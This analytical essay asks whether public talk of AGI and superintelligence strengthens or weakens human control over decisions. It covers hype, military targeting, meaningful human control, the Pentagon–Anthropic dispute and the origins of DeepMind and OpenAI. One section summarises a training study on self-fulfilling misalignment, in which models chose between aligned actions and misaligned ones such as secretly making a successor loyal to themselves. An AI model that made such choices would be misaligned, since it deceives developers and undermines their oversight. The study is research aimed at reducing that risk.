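# Does talking about advanced AI help or harm human control over decisions?

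## What is the dispute, and what counts as human control over a decision?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds people in nearly all of them. Advanced-AI talk is public and expert discussion of either, including promises, warnings, forecasts and plans. People who study AI disagree about whether this talk helps or harms human control over decisions. Some hold that it makes people overestimate today's AI and so hand over decisions they should keep. Others hold that people will lose control when it matters most unless they reason about very powerful AI beforehand.

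Elements of both views appeared at a meeting of specialists in AI, international relations and national security, held on 6 and 7 October 2025 by Perry World House, the University of Pennsylvania's centre for global affairs. Henry and Shattuck's summary, *The Future of Artificial Intelligence Governance and International Politics*, reports that participants criticised the "AGI race" between the United States and China as ill-defined, because its timelines and metrics keep shifting and nobody can tell what would count as victory. They considered comparisons with the Manhattan Project a distraction from securing energy and spreading the AI that already exists. Yet the experts who discussed AGI also recommended extensive scenario planning for it. These positions are compatible, since a planner can think the race slogan is empty and still want a defence ministry to rehearse what it would do.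 The difficulty is how to discuss AGI seriously without encouraging talk of a race.

Part of the dispute arises because people define AGI differently. Henry and Shattuck describe it as a model that equals or beats human experts across a broad range of tasks and can also improve itself. In *The End of the Loop*, a US Army lawyer's article about military AI, DiNapoli (2026) defines it more simply as computers that reach a human level of intelligence. Including self-improvement makes a large difference, because a machine that rewrites itself could change the situation within months, while one that only does a professional's work might take many years to spread through offices. People who agree on a date for AGI can therefore expect quite different consequences.

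### Two causal chains

Critics argue that promising AI will soon outthink every analyst and warning of the same thing both raise the audience's opinion of AI. Such claims are hype when they go beyond the evidence and influence money, attention or policy. In the critics' account, hype leads ministers and managers to turn from development, the building of AI systems, to deployment, their use in real decisions. They deploy AI sooner than tests would justify, and for weightier decisions, partly for fear that a rival will do it first. Staff then receive more AI output than they can judge and begin to approve it without proper scrutiny. Humans lose control at that last step, which can happen even if AGI never exists. The argument is strong because it concerns systems and offices that exist now, so researchers can test every step.

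The Perry World House discussions support the early links. Henry and Shattuck report that the competitive narrative influences industrial policy and market expectations, and that several speakers saw corporate and investor incentives intensifying the rhetoric, as had happened with cyber a decade before. The discussions give less support to the link from expectations to deployment, because participants complained that AGI talk drew attention away from deployment. They said American firms seemed enthralled by AGI while China put existing models to work in its economy and government, and that the United States lagged in diffusion, the spread of a technology's use. If they are right, AGI talk may slow the deployment that critics expect it to speed up. The two countries differ in too many other ways for this comparison to settle the matter, but it does mean the link can't be taken for granted.

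Talk about advanced AI does accompany its deployment. On 30 September 2026 US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which is to build and supply autonomous and robotic systems across the armed forces. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, he named "superintelligence", along with cheap computing and commercial manufacturing, among the things that had already spread low-cost precision strike. Superintelligence usually means AI that outthinks people at nearly everything, which cheap drones don't need, so he was using the word very loosely. His use of it doesn't show that talk of superintelligence influenced the decision. The war in Ukraine, where drones account for an estimated 70% of Russian casualties, gave the Pentagon a separate reason to want such a command.

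People who urge preparation consider how the same talk affects a different audience, the lawyers, engineers and officers who would have to build safeguards. They argue that when someone describes a future in which machines could take over a whole class of decisions, others work out where control would fail and write rules, tests and fallback procedures. Those safeguards are then ready at a critical moment, a short period in which a choice about handing authority to AI is hard to reverse. Without the talk, people still have to make that choice, but they have never thought about it and their rivals are pressing them to hurry.

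Timing carries most of the weight in this argument. Lead time is how long a safeguard takes from first proposal to working practice. Warning time is the interval between evidence that convinces most decision-makers and the critical moment itself. Suppose that a safeguard has a lead time of eight years and that the convincing evidence comes three years ahead. The work then has to start five years before most decision-makers believe in the danger:

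start of work before convincing evidence = lead time − warning time = 8 − 3 = 5 years.

During those five years, the work can only be based on reasoning about machines that nobody has seen yet. If the warning time is longer than the lead time, institutions can wait for the evidence before starting.

Experience with autonomous weapons suggests that lead times can be long. States had discussed such weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported that on 21 November 2026 they agreed to spend two more years developing an instrument, without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The UN Secretary-General had wanted states to conclude one by the end of 2026. This supports the claim that safeguards are slow, but it casts doubt on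 the rest of the argument, because a decade of early talk had not yet produced a binding rule. The argument is also in doubt if AGI emerges gradually and reinforces existing power relations, as members of the Perry World House panel on AGI expected. There may then be no short, decisive period to prepare for, and ordinary adjustment might be enough.

Both chains can hold at once, so proving one doesn't refute the other. A single speech about superintelligence might lead a ministry's procurement office to buy targeting software this year, which would weaken human control over many ordinary decisions now. It might also lead the ministry's legal office to draft rules for a handover of authority that comes much later, if at all, and those rules would strengthen control over a few decisions with lasting consequences. The net effect depends on how much deployment the talk adds beyond what war, price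 and competition would have brought anyway, how much it improves safeguards, and whether they arrive in time.

### What makes control meaningful

The term "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets by themselves after a person activates them. That person may not know precisely which target the weapon will strike, or when and where, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. In 2013 Richard Moyes of Article 36, a disarmament organisation, called on the British government to regulate such weapons, and he put "meaningful human control over individual attacks" at the centre of the effort. Wood (2026), in a philosophical study of the concept, observes that Moyes and his organisation at first gave only a passing idea of what it required. Moyes later refined it with the researcher Heather Roff.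 Project Ploughshares' *Meaningful human control and AI-enabled warfare* lists the conditions that they regarded as essential:

- technology that behaves predictably and reliably
- transparent systems
- accurate information for the user
- an opportunity to act and intervene in time
- mechanisms for accountability

A shorter definition covers most of this and also applies to decisions that do not involve weapons. A person has meaningful human control when she understands a decision well enough, and has enough time and authority, to change its outcome. Reliability, transparency and accurate information help her understand the decision. To intervene, she needs both time and the authority to refuse. Accountability is useful alongside control but cannot replace it, because a court could hold an officer responsible for a strike that she had no real chance to stop.

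Suppose an officer receives 600 target recommendations in a ten-hour shift, which leaves her one minute for each. In that minute she would have to study the sensor data, find out whether civilians are nearby, and weigh the likely harm to them against the military gain. She has full authority and a working reject button, but in practice she presses "approve", and at the end of the shift the log shows 600 human decisions. Henry and Shattuck call a person in this position a "rubber stamp". Such a person is overloaded with model outputs and subject to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation when other evidence should prompt doubt.

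More time would not always solve her problem. Davidovic (2022), in *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?*, describes another imagined case, in which a system identifies targets better than people do. During testing, the operators keep distrusting it whenever a legitimate target stands beside something that looks like a school bus but is not one. The developers remove that object from the display. Results improve and the operators stop hesitating, but they have also lost the cue that made them think twice. Davidovic concludes that if tests show a system is safer without a person approving each target, safety cannot be the reason to keep the person there, and that the appearance of control may distract from better remedies, including refusing to use AI for some purposes.

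Officials often answer such worries by saying that a human remains "in the loop". In military usage, a person is in the loop when she takes part directly in the system's decisions, on the loop when the system runs by itself but she can override it, and off the loop when she can do nothing after launch. DiNapoli objects that these labels don't specify how good her involvement must be. They also depend on which process one is describing. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop for driving the car but on the loop for keeping a distance from the car ahead. The officer with 600 recommendations is in the loop on any reading, so having a human in the loop guarantees little human control over the decision.

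Wood, by contrast, argues that a weapon can be off the loop and still under meaningful control. Someone who sets a thermostat in the morning and cannot touch it again all day still controls the temperature, because the device carries out her choice. Wood argues that a commander can likewise fix the operational limits and the permitted targets before launch, and the weapon then carries out her will. The argument holds to the extent that she can foresee what the weapon will do within those limits. She has to apply her understanding before launch, and if the surroundings then change in ways she did not anticipate, it is too late to use it.

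### Why the Pentagon prefers "judgment"

The US Defense Department avoids the word "control". Its policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Henry and Shattuck say the principled reason is that no standard of control exists for weapons without AI. A crew cannot steer an unguided rocket after firing it, and nobody calls the rocket unlawful for that reason. Project Ploughshares reports that Roff has come to a similar view. She worries that requiring physical control makes older and more harmful weapons look preferable just because a human pushes the button.

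Other reasons are strategic. According to Project Ploughshares, the United States fears that the stricter term would invite scrutiny of its existing systems and add human checks that slow its responses, and it believes that China and Russia would ignore any restriction. These motives explain why a flexible word appeals, but they do not make the argument from ordinary weapons wrong.

The two standards are more alike on paper than the dispute suggests. The directive calls for systems that trained operators can readily understand, with transparent feedback on their status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off, which resembles Roff and Moyes's list. DiNapoli argues that the department already applies meaningful human control in a disjointed way and should adopt it openly for targeting. The UN's expert group now uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control",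 which accommodates both positions. The word "meaningful" is also imprecise. Holland Michel (2026), in *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, points out that some people take it to require a hand on the trigger, while others would count an engineer who coded part of the targeting years earlier.

The choice of word starts to matter when practice changes. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 and now envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to a Bloomberg report in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. The department could call a monitor's role "appropriate judgment" without saying how many actions she watches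 at once, whereas a test of her understanding, time and authority would require that number.

### Control over what?

The officer's minute concerns control over a single decision. An institution's control over its decisions is the power to choose which kinds go to a machine, check the results, and take the decisions back. Roff is describing this institutional control when she places control over force in processes, rules and institutions. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for treating the whole chain of software that fuses sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right, because a rule about the drone alone would not cover most of what determines the strike.

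The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) also addresses control at the institutional level. It gave the Pentagon 90 days from June 2026 to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered yearly reviews after that, citing how quickly AI capabilities change. Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, note that it places accountability for AI in the military chain of command rather than with outside regulators. The memorandum also requires agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit government use of their technology. This gives agencies more control over their suppliers and weakens a check that suppliers might have placed on government use of AI.

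An institution can have control at one of these levels without the other. A ministry might let a machine make thousands of small choices that no person reviews and still be able to switch it off within the hour. Another might have a person carefully review every decision but have dismissed the staff who could do the work without the software. The second ministry would look better in any audit of single decisions, but it would find it much harder to change course. A rule that keeps AI out of nuclear launch also belongs to the institutional level, because it removes a whole class of decisions from the machine in advance.

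Control over AI development as a whole is broader still. It is the ability of governments, companies and the public to decide how fast and in what direction AI advances, and to stop a project that has become too dangerous. Rules about how AI is used may have little effect on it. According to Breaking Defense, Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official responsible for policy on emerging capabilities, told reporters that Directive 3000.09 does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon and does not cover science and technology work. An army could therefore comply fully with the directive while laboratories kept developing new systems.

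Much of the dispute arises because the two sides mean control over different things without saying so. Critics of advanced-AI talk tend to mean control over single decisions and over the institutions that have bought more AI than they can supervise. People who urge preparation tend to mean control over AI development as a whole and over the few institutional choices that would permanently hand over authority. An experiment on hurried operators therefore cannot show whether governments could halt a dangerous project, and states could agree on a sound treaty about AI development while the officer keeps approving a target every minute.

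## How could talk of powerful AI push it into more decisions?

The critics are right only if talk about the future changes what offices do today. They argue that hype draws investment into AI companies, which then have to earn the money back and so press governments and firms to buy. Buyers would then rush to use unreliable systems for real decisions, which is where people would lose control. The evidence is fairly good for the early steps but thin for this last one.

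### From a promise to a purchase

Politicians have heard the claims. Shortly before Donald Trump's second inauguration, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told him that AGI would arrive within his term. In September 2024, Senator Richard Blumenthal had told a hearing on AI oversight that the latest prediction was "one to three years". Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, and Kahn collected these statements in *The Cost of the AGI Delusion*, a 2025 essay that Vandenbroeck republished. Their examples show that high expectations can lead politicians in different directions. A bipartisan US commission on relations with China called for an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. Senator Mike Rounds responded with a bill that would make the Pentagon set up an AGI steering committee, which, like Blumenthal's hearing, is closer to preparing for AI than to buying it.

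Expectations of powerful AI also attract investment. In April 2025 OpenAI raised up to $40 billion, then the largest funding round by any private technology start-up. The round's explicit purpose was to fund AGI research, according to *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025). *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (Lindsay, 2025) cites a Morgan Stanley forecast of $3 trillion of investment in US data centres by 2029.

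It is harder to say how much of this depends on AGI. *The AI Bubble and the U.S. Economy* (Storm, 2025) traces the boom to a belief that AI will raise profits by making workers much more productive. An investor could believe this and expect only very good office software. Belsunces Gonçalves himself mentions reports that OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to define AGI by profits of at least $100 billion. Under that definition, investing in AGI is nearly the same as investing in a profitable product.

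The companies then need customers. The day after the inauguration, Alexandr Wang, who ran the AI company Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement that told Trump "America Must Win the AI War" and linked to a five-point plan, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. In *How to Study the Phenomenon of Tech Hype* (Hendrix, 2026), a recorded discussion among researchers and a journalist, Belsunces Gonçalves suggests that the military is an attractive customer because defence contracts are a way to turn public money into a return on very large private investments. He adds that he does not want to offer a simplistic causal story, which is fair, since he has no contract records to show that investors' needs decided a particular purchase.

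Low prices are another sign of pressure. Horowitz and Kahn note that in 2025 companies including OpenAI and Anthropic were willing to let US agencies use their language models almost for free, which looks like a push by sellers to establish themselves. This probably weakens scrutiny too, because an office that pays almost nothing for a tool has less reason to write down what the tool is for and test whether it works.

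### Promises that nobody can check yet

Most hype collapses when a product disappoints. Belsunces Gonçalves, a sociologist of technology, tries to explain why hype about AGI has lasted much longer. He calls it "deep hype", a long-running habit of overpromising in which people predict that a technology will transform civilisation, but at a time too undefined for anyone to check the prediction now. Promoters of a narrow technology such as insulin find it hard to recover from failure because the technology has a definite job, but AGI has no agreed job, so its promoters can always move to another promise.

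He identifies nine uncertainties that keep the promise open. Four concern AGI itself: what the term means, what people would use it for, when it will arrive and how it will make money. The other five concern its effects on government, the economy, rivalry between states, human survival and ethics. Altman used uncertainty about dates in September 2024, when he said that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away. Two thousand days would run to 2030 and four thousand to 2035, so investors could hear an urgent deadline while Altman risked little embarrassment before the 2030s.

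Belsunces Gonçalves also describes "sociotechnical fictions", imagined futures that people mistake for technical knowledge because engineers and scientists present them. Venture capitalists reward such stories because they accept many failures in return for a few enormous successes. A founder with a vague, enormous promise can therefore attract more investors than one with a modest product and a delivery date.

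He illustrates this theory with selected statements by prominent people. He does not compare companies that talked about AGI with similar companies that didn't, or trace the money to any procurement office. Some of the best-known claims also fit his definition badly, because they include dates. In a clip in the Hendrix discussion, Elon Musk predicts AI smarter than any human by the end of that year or the next. Altman's promise to Trump has a deadline of January 2029. Other dated forecasts are harder to prove wrong. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2028, which is compatible with either outcome.

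Belsunces Gonçalves sometimes writes as though AGI were known to be infeasible, but nobody can yet verify that, just as nobody can yet verify that AGI is coming. He himself cites both researchers who think current methods cannot reach AGI and researchers who think language models already have. If AGI arrived, his account of how vague promises attract money would still hold, but his description of AGI as a fiction would be wrong.

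### Why fear can sell the same products

Fear of powerful AI, like hope, can lead governments to adopt it. Lindsay, who studies technology and war at Georgia Tech, argues that dreams of an AGI paradise and nightmares of an AGI apocalypse both help sell AI products and policies. A minister may buy AI out of hope for what it might achieve or fear of facing a rival who has it. Defence contractors and the offices that order from them benefit in both cases. Lindsay sees a precedent in cybersecurity, where people exaggerated the threat of catastrophic cyberwar even though espionage was far more common.

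His title refers to eschatology, religious teaching about the end of the world, because he thinks much writing on AGI has the same form. He also accuses this writing of contradicting itself, and in logic anything follows from a contradiction. His main example is a book on AI by Henry Kissinger, Eric Schmidt and Craig Mundie. They predict that leaders will be unable to trust even their most solid intelligence, and also that machines will kill with little uncertainty. But both predictions can come true if a weapon precisely hits a target that analysts have misidentified.

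The argument from incentives is stronger, and it doesn't depend on Lindsay's opinion that the chance of AGI by 2027, 2030 or 2041 is roughly zero. But it shows only that people have a motive to exaggerate. A firm that sells flood defences profits from flood warnings, but engineers still have to measure the river to find out whether the warnings are accurate. Lindsay also doesn't show that fear led officials to buy AI they would otherwise have rejected.

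Lee Vinsel, who teaches science and technology studies at Virginia Tech, coined "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a technology's inflated claims and turns them into dangers. Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* connects the term to the writer Cory Doctorow's complaint that Meta's managers want investors to believe its advertising can make people buy almost anything. Someone who warns that Meta has a mind-control ray has accepted that claim and objects only on moral grounds. In a podcast with Vinsel, Vice applied the idea to fears that AGI will launch nuclear weapons or turn everyone into paperclips.

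Critics of hype have trouble avoiding adding to it. The political scientist Jascha Bareis concedes in the Hendrix discussion that criticising a sensational claim also publicises it and uses up attention. Vinsel's remedy is to choose different topics. NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarises his 2024 complaint that researchers who denounce technology's harms keep studying fashionable inventions that few people use yet and that cannot be causing those harms.

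This advice works well for researchers who want to help people already hurt by existing software. It works less well for people who have to prepare for a new capability, because they must study machines before they are in wide use. The label "criti-hype" also fits only if the claim is inflated, and often nobody knows that at the time. If an engineer warns of a capability that models acquire a year later, she was forecasting, even if some company's share price rose when she spoke. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of AI forecasts, makes the related charge that people who warned AGI was near, hoping to slow it down, sped it up.

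### From a purchase to a decision

Buying a system does not yet hand it any decisions. Belsunces Gonçalves cites a 2024 argument by Thais that exaggerated claims lead to the premature deployment of unreliable technology, but he does not supply a case where that happened. A more detailed explanation comes, somewhat indirectly, from a dispute about research. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, in *Stop Treating ‘AGI’ as the North-star Goal of AI Research*, argue that the pursuit of AGI makes six existing problems worse:

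- people share a term and wrongly assume that they share a goal
- vague concepts lead to badly designed studies
- researchers present political and ethical choices as purely technical ones
- fashion, incentives and luck decide which goals they pursue
- developers rely on a tool's generality to put off decisions about what it should do
- communities and outside experts have no say in the goals

Putting off those decisions, which they call "generality debt", matters most for control. A buyer can test software that reads X-rays for fractures by counting the fractures it misses. If the system is supposed to do anything, the buyer can't run a test like that until somebody chooses a task. If nobody does, the system gets its first real test in use, on whichever decisions the staff happen to give it. The warning about bad studies also applies here, since nobody can design a proper evaluation without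 a definite target.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend setting highly specific goals, allowing many different ones, and including more people in choosing them. They acknowledge that contested ideas do no harm as long as people don't ignore the disagreement. Doctors have never agreed on what health is, yet they run good trials because each trial specifies its own outcome. Similarly, an agency could buy a model from a company that constantly talks about AGI and still test it properly on one task. A vague ambition like AGI becomes dangerous only when it replaces a specific goal. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that this happens but don't measure how often.

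Figures on failed projects suggest that hype about AI often doesn't lead to its use in decisions. Horowitz and Kahn cite industry surveys in which 88% of AI pilots never reached production. If that rate held for a ministry that started 50 pilots because of AGI talk, six would reach production. They also cite a forecast by the IT company Gartner that by 2027 firms will scrap 40% of their deployments of "agentic" systems, which plan and carry out tasks with little human oversight. These numbers describe companies in 2025, and the models have changed since. They also don't show whether the reliable systems are the ones that survive, and even one of the ministry's six could do a lot of damage if it helped decide who gets arrested.

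### Does AGI talk slow adoption instead?

Horowitz and Kahn, like the Perry World House participants, worry that Washington's fixation on AGI could hold back the use of existing AI. They expect AI to spread as electricity did. Volta built a battery in 1799 and Tesla developed alternating current in the late 1880s, but most homes did not have power outlets until many years later, and no inventor or country captured the whole market. Believers in a race to AGI instead expect the winner to improve its machines so quickly that nobody else can catch up.

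On this view, a government gains by training its staff, repairing its data systems and buying useful tools. Horowitz and Kahn consider this closer to China's approach. China's AI Plus Initiative aims for widespread adoption of AI across industries by 2027.

Nobody has measured this effect either, and China remains a poor comparison. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, described China as "nanoseconds behind" the United States in AI, and Semafor's *Chasing AGI could backfire for US, experts say* (2025) attributed that position partly to China's huge manufacturing base. A country with more factories would install more industrial robots however much its politicians talked about superintelligence. Horowitz and Kahn conclude mostly with a warning that pursuing AGI must not come at the expense of near-term adoption, and they don't ask officials to stop thinking about AGI.

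The two claims are easier to reconcile because they concern different decisions. Horowitz and Kahn list energy use, predictive maintenance, logistics, supply chains and acquisition paperwork. Critics of hype are concerned with policing, visas, targeting and surveillance. Talk of AGI could take staff and money from the first group while bringing ambitious, poorly specified systems into the second. For example, a defence ministry might spend its budget on an all-purpose command assistant and go ten years without updating its spare-parts software. It would then have adopted less AI overall but used more of it in decisions that people should make.

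So the pace of adoption does not by itself determine how much control humans keep. Delaying AI for spare parts, for example, does not protect human judgment over the use of force. Horowitz and Kahn want government staff to be trained on automation bias, and an office that adopts a modest tool with that training may keep better control than one that waits and then rushes to buy a large system.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

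In a 2026 dispute, the Pentagon demanded permission to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic held a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first developer of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, to deploy it on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). The company refused to let the government use Claude for mass domestic surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon wanted both limits removed. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic enforced the limits through its contract terms and through safeguards in the models.

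Anthropic justified its limit on weapons by pointing to weaknesses in current AI. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that frontier systems were "not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". Anthropic said that it had offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable, and that the Pentagon had not accepted. The Pentagon denied wanting the uses that worried the company. According to DW, its spokesman Sean Parnell said the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If he was right, the two sides disagreed more about whether a supplier could forbid these uses than about whether the military should pursue them.

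On 27 February 2026 Trump and Hegseth announced that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. Hegseth issued a formal order on 3 March, and his department's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove the company's products. In August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, set aside one designation because the statute behind it applies only when an adversary might commit sabotage or subversion. But on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the exclusion under a broader statute.

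Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to block functions the department considered authorised and necessary, ETV Bharat reported in *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The fear had some basis in experience. *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), from the conservative outlet PJ Media, describes a court record in which Claude refused some government requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material about violence. A later disagreement over a sensitive overseas operation increased the department's doubts.

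These are ordinary reasons for a military customer to be unhappy. An army would also object if a truck manufacturer reserved the right to veto some journeys made under lawful orders. None of the reasons reported from the judgment depends on AGI, since they concern a model that the department already had and wanted to use more freely. Judge Lin pointed to another motive, writing that the government wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising it, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. The appeals court rejected the company's claim of retaliation, so the role of politics remains in doubt.

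AGI talk may have had an earlier influence. It helped AI companies raise the money to build their models, and it may have made a military role seem urgent to the companies' leaders. PC Gamer quotes Amodei's belief in the "existential importance of using AI" from the same statement in which he refused the Pentagon's terms. Scientific American reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed to loosen safeguards for the Pentagon's unclassified systems, but competition for a large customer would be enough to explain that without AGI talk.

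The dispute also does not fit the hype sequence in one respect. Anthropic had every reason to advertise its product, but it told the Pentagon that the product was not good enough for a particular job, and the Pentagon pressed for wider permission anyway. Marché Arends, a journalist in the Hendrix discussion, calls even this a "PR masterclass", in which Anthropic turned a regulatory conflict into a display of virtue. She may be right that it helped Anthropic's reputation, but exaggerated claims would be an odd explanation for the Pentagon's demand, which was for uses that Anthropic itself called unreliable.

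### What AI does without any hype

If ordinary demand is enough to push AI into more decisions, exposing hype will not stop the spread. Blix and Glimmer make this argument from the political left in *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*. They define hype as a promise that AI can do something it can't do, or won't be able to do soon, so calling AI hype is a technical criticism. They think this criticism misses institutions that get what they want from AI even when it works badly.

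Blix and Glimmer's clearest case is the US State Department's "Catch and Revoke" programme, which uses AI to search social media and cancel the visas of foreigners whose speech conflicts with the government's foreign policy goals. Such a system will flag the wrong people. But if the department wants more deportations and a general fear of speaking out, scale helps it more than accuracy does. Errors may add to the fear, because nobody can tell who will be next. Blix and Glimmer say the same of facial recognition in policing, which misidentifies Black people more often than white people and lets an officer blame the algorithm for a wrongful arrest.

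Blix and Glimmer also discuss wages. An employer who tells staff that AI could replace them gains bargaining power, whether or not it could do their jobs equally well. Hype matters more here than Blix and Glimmer allow. The threat frightens a translator only if she believes that the software is good enough, or that her employer thinks so, and people who promise imminent AGI encourage that belief.

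Blix and Glimmer concede that they don't know whether State Department officials overestimate their tools. They infer the officials' aims from conduct, such as going ahead with the arrest of Mahmoud Khalil after agents learned that he was a permanent resident rather than a student on a visa. This inference is reasonable for one case but weaker for a whole programme. If it is correct, the officials know what the system does and choose to keep its errors, so they still control the decisions and are using that control to harm people. More time to review each case would not change the outcome they want.

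### A route through training data

Talk about dangerous AI could also affect AI systems directly, even if no investor or official believes it. Developers train language models on huge collections of text, including science fiction, news and research about AI systems that deceive people or seize power. A model might learn from such text how an AI is supposed to behave, and then behave that way. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment. Misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with what developers and users intend.

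Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran what they describe as the first controlled study of the idea. They trained four versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, each on about 550 billion tokens, or fragments of words. The baseline used ordinary web text. For the filtered version, the researchers removed documents that a blocklist linked to AI or to sinister non-human minds, which made up 9.3% of the main training text. For the other two versions, they added roughly 1% artificial documents to the ordinary text. These documents described AI systems taking the misaligned action in one version and the aligned action in the other.

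The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 short scenarios with two possible actions. In one scenario, the model has to design its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the scenarios from articles and textbooks on AI safety. The artificial documents covered only situations from the article scenarios, so the textbook scenarios tested whether any effect carried over to new situations.

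| Training text | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| AI-related text removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding the stories of misbehaviour had a small effect, which disappeared on the textbook questions. A model that picked at random would choose the misaligned action 50% of the time, so the rise from 45% to 51% could reflect less consistent answers rather than a learned preference for misbehaviour. Removing AI-related text had a larger effect, but the blocklist removed neutral and hopeful discussion of AI along with the warnings, so the result doesn't show what removing the warnings alone would do.

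Developers train commercial models further by rewarding helpful and safe answers. Tice and colleagues gave all four versions the same further training. When also instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the baseline chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, and the version trained on the aligned documents did so 9% of the time. Surprisingly, the version that had read extra stories of misaligned AI also behaved better than the baseline. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to remove. But when they added such stories only near the end of the initial training, some of the increase in misalignment remained after the further training.

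The experiments have large limitations, most of which Tice and colleagues acknowledge. The models chose between two written answers, which is very different from acting over hours with real tools. They were also much smaller than leading commercial models and were trained without some of the methods that AI companies now use. Each training run took about 20,000 hours of computing on an advanced chip, so the researchers could not repeat the runs to see how much the results vary by chance. The aligned documents also lowered the models' average score across seven tests of general ability by 2 to 4 percentage points.

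Many of the helpful documents described an AI system that considered deceiving people or grabbing power, and then explained why it did otherwise. Developers can add such documents late in training and in small amounts. A version that received them only in the final 1% of its initial training made the misaligned choice 15.2% of the time after further training, compared with 13.2% for the version that received them throughout. If the same holds for much larger models, developers could counter the effect of gloomy text about AI without asking writers to stop publishing warnings about its dangers.

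## Did warnings help start the race to build powerful AI?

Gary Marcus charges that people who warned about AGI sped it up. Historians can check this against documents, many of which are now public because Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued the company and Sam Altman. The documents are fairly good evidence that warnings help explain why OpenAI exists. They are weaker evidence that warnings explain why AI advanced so quickly, and the evidence that warnings set the United States and China racing is weaker still.

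### DeepMind's first investor

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher, helped spread the idea that AI could become powerful enough to destroy people. He also hosted an annual AI conference that the investor Peter Thiel funded. According to LittleSis, a database of connections among powerful people, Demis Hassabis met Thiel there and secured his backing for DeepMind, which Hassabis founded in 2010 with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. Business Insider, citing the New York Times, reports that Hassabis talked about chess at a party at Thiel's home because he knew Thiel loved the game. Thiel agreed to meet the three founders the next day and later invested about $2.25 million.

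Yudkowsky therefore gave Hassabis access to Thiel, a rich man, when few investors would consider AGI. But Hassabis said he had prepared for the meeting for a year, so he already had a company in mind and had picked Thiel as a backer. The *Book review* of *The Infinity Machine*, a book about Hassabis and DeepMind, reports that Thiel was comfortable investing in 2010 partly because hardly anyone else would, so the danger of AI was apparently not what attracted him. By late 2012 he found DeepMind too expensive and too mainstream, and he stopped investing. The company ran short of money and sold itself to Google in 2014.

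Jaan Tallinn, an investor who also funds research on AI risk, says his fund joined only DeepMind's second and third funding rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company. He wrote this in a reply to the forum post *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel* to correct the claim, which people sometimes make, that he was another original backer.

Altman gives Yudkowsky much more credit. In February 2023 he posted that Yudkowsky had, in his opinion, "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said that Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Smoking Robot (2023), a newsletter, presents the post as Altman retaliating against a man who had all but blamed him for humanity's coming end. A remark made in a quarrel is poor evidence that Yudkowsky did more than anyone else, especially since Google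 later paid for so much of DeepMind's work. Still, the claim about DeepMind's funding agrees with the other accounts, and Altman knows better than most people what influenced his own decision to start OpenAI.

### A laboratory to beat Google

In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which argues that people could permanently lose control to a machine much more capable than they are. Musk and Altman publicly recommended the book. The prospect of superintelligence both frightened and attracted Altman. He wrote about the danger on his blog in 2015, but as NonZero Newsletter points out, he also wrote there that superintelligence might help people upload themselves and "live forever in computers".

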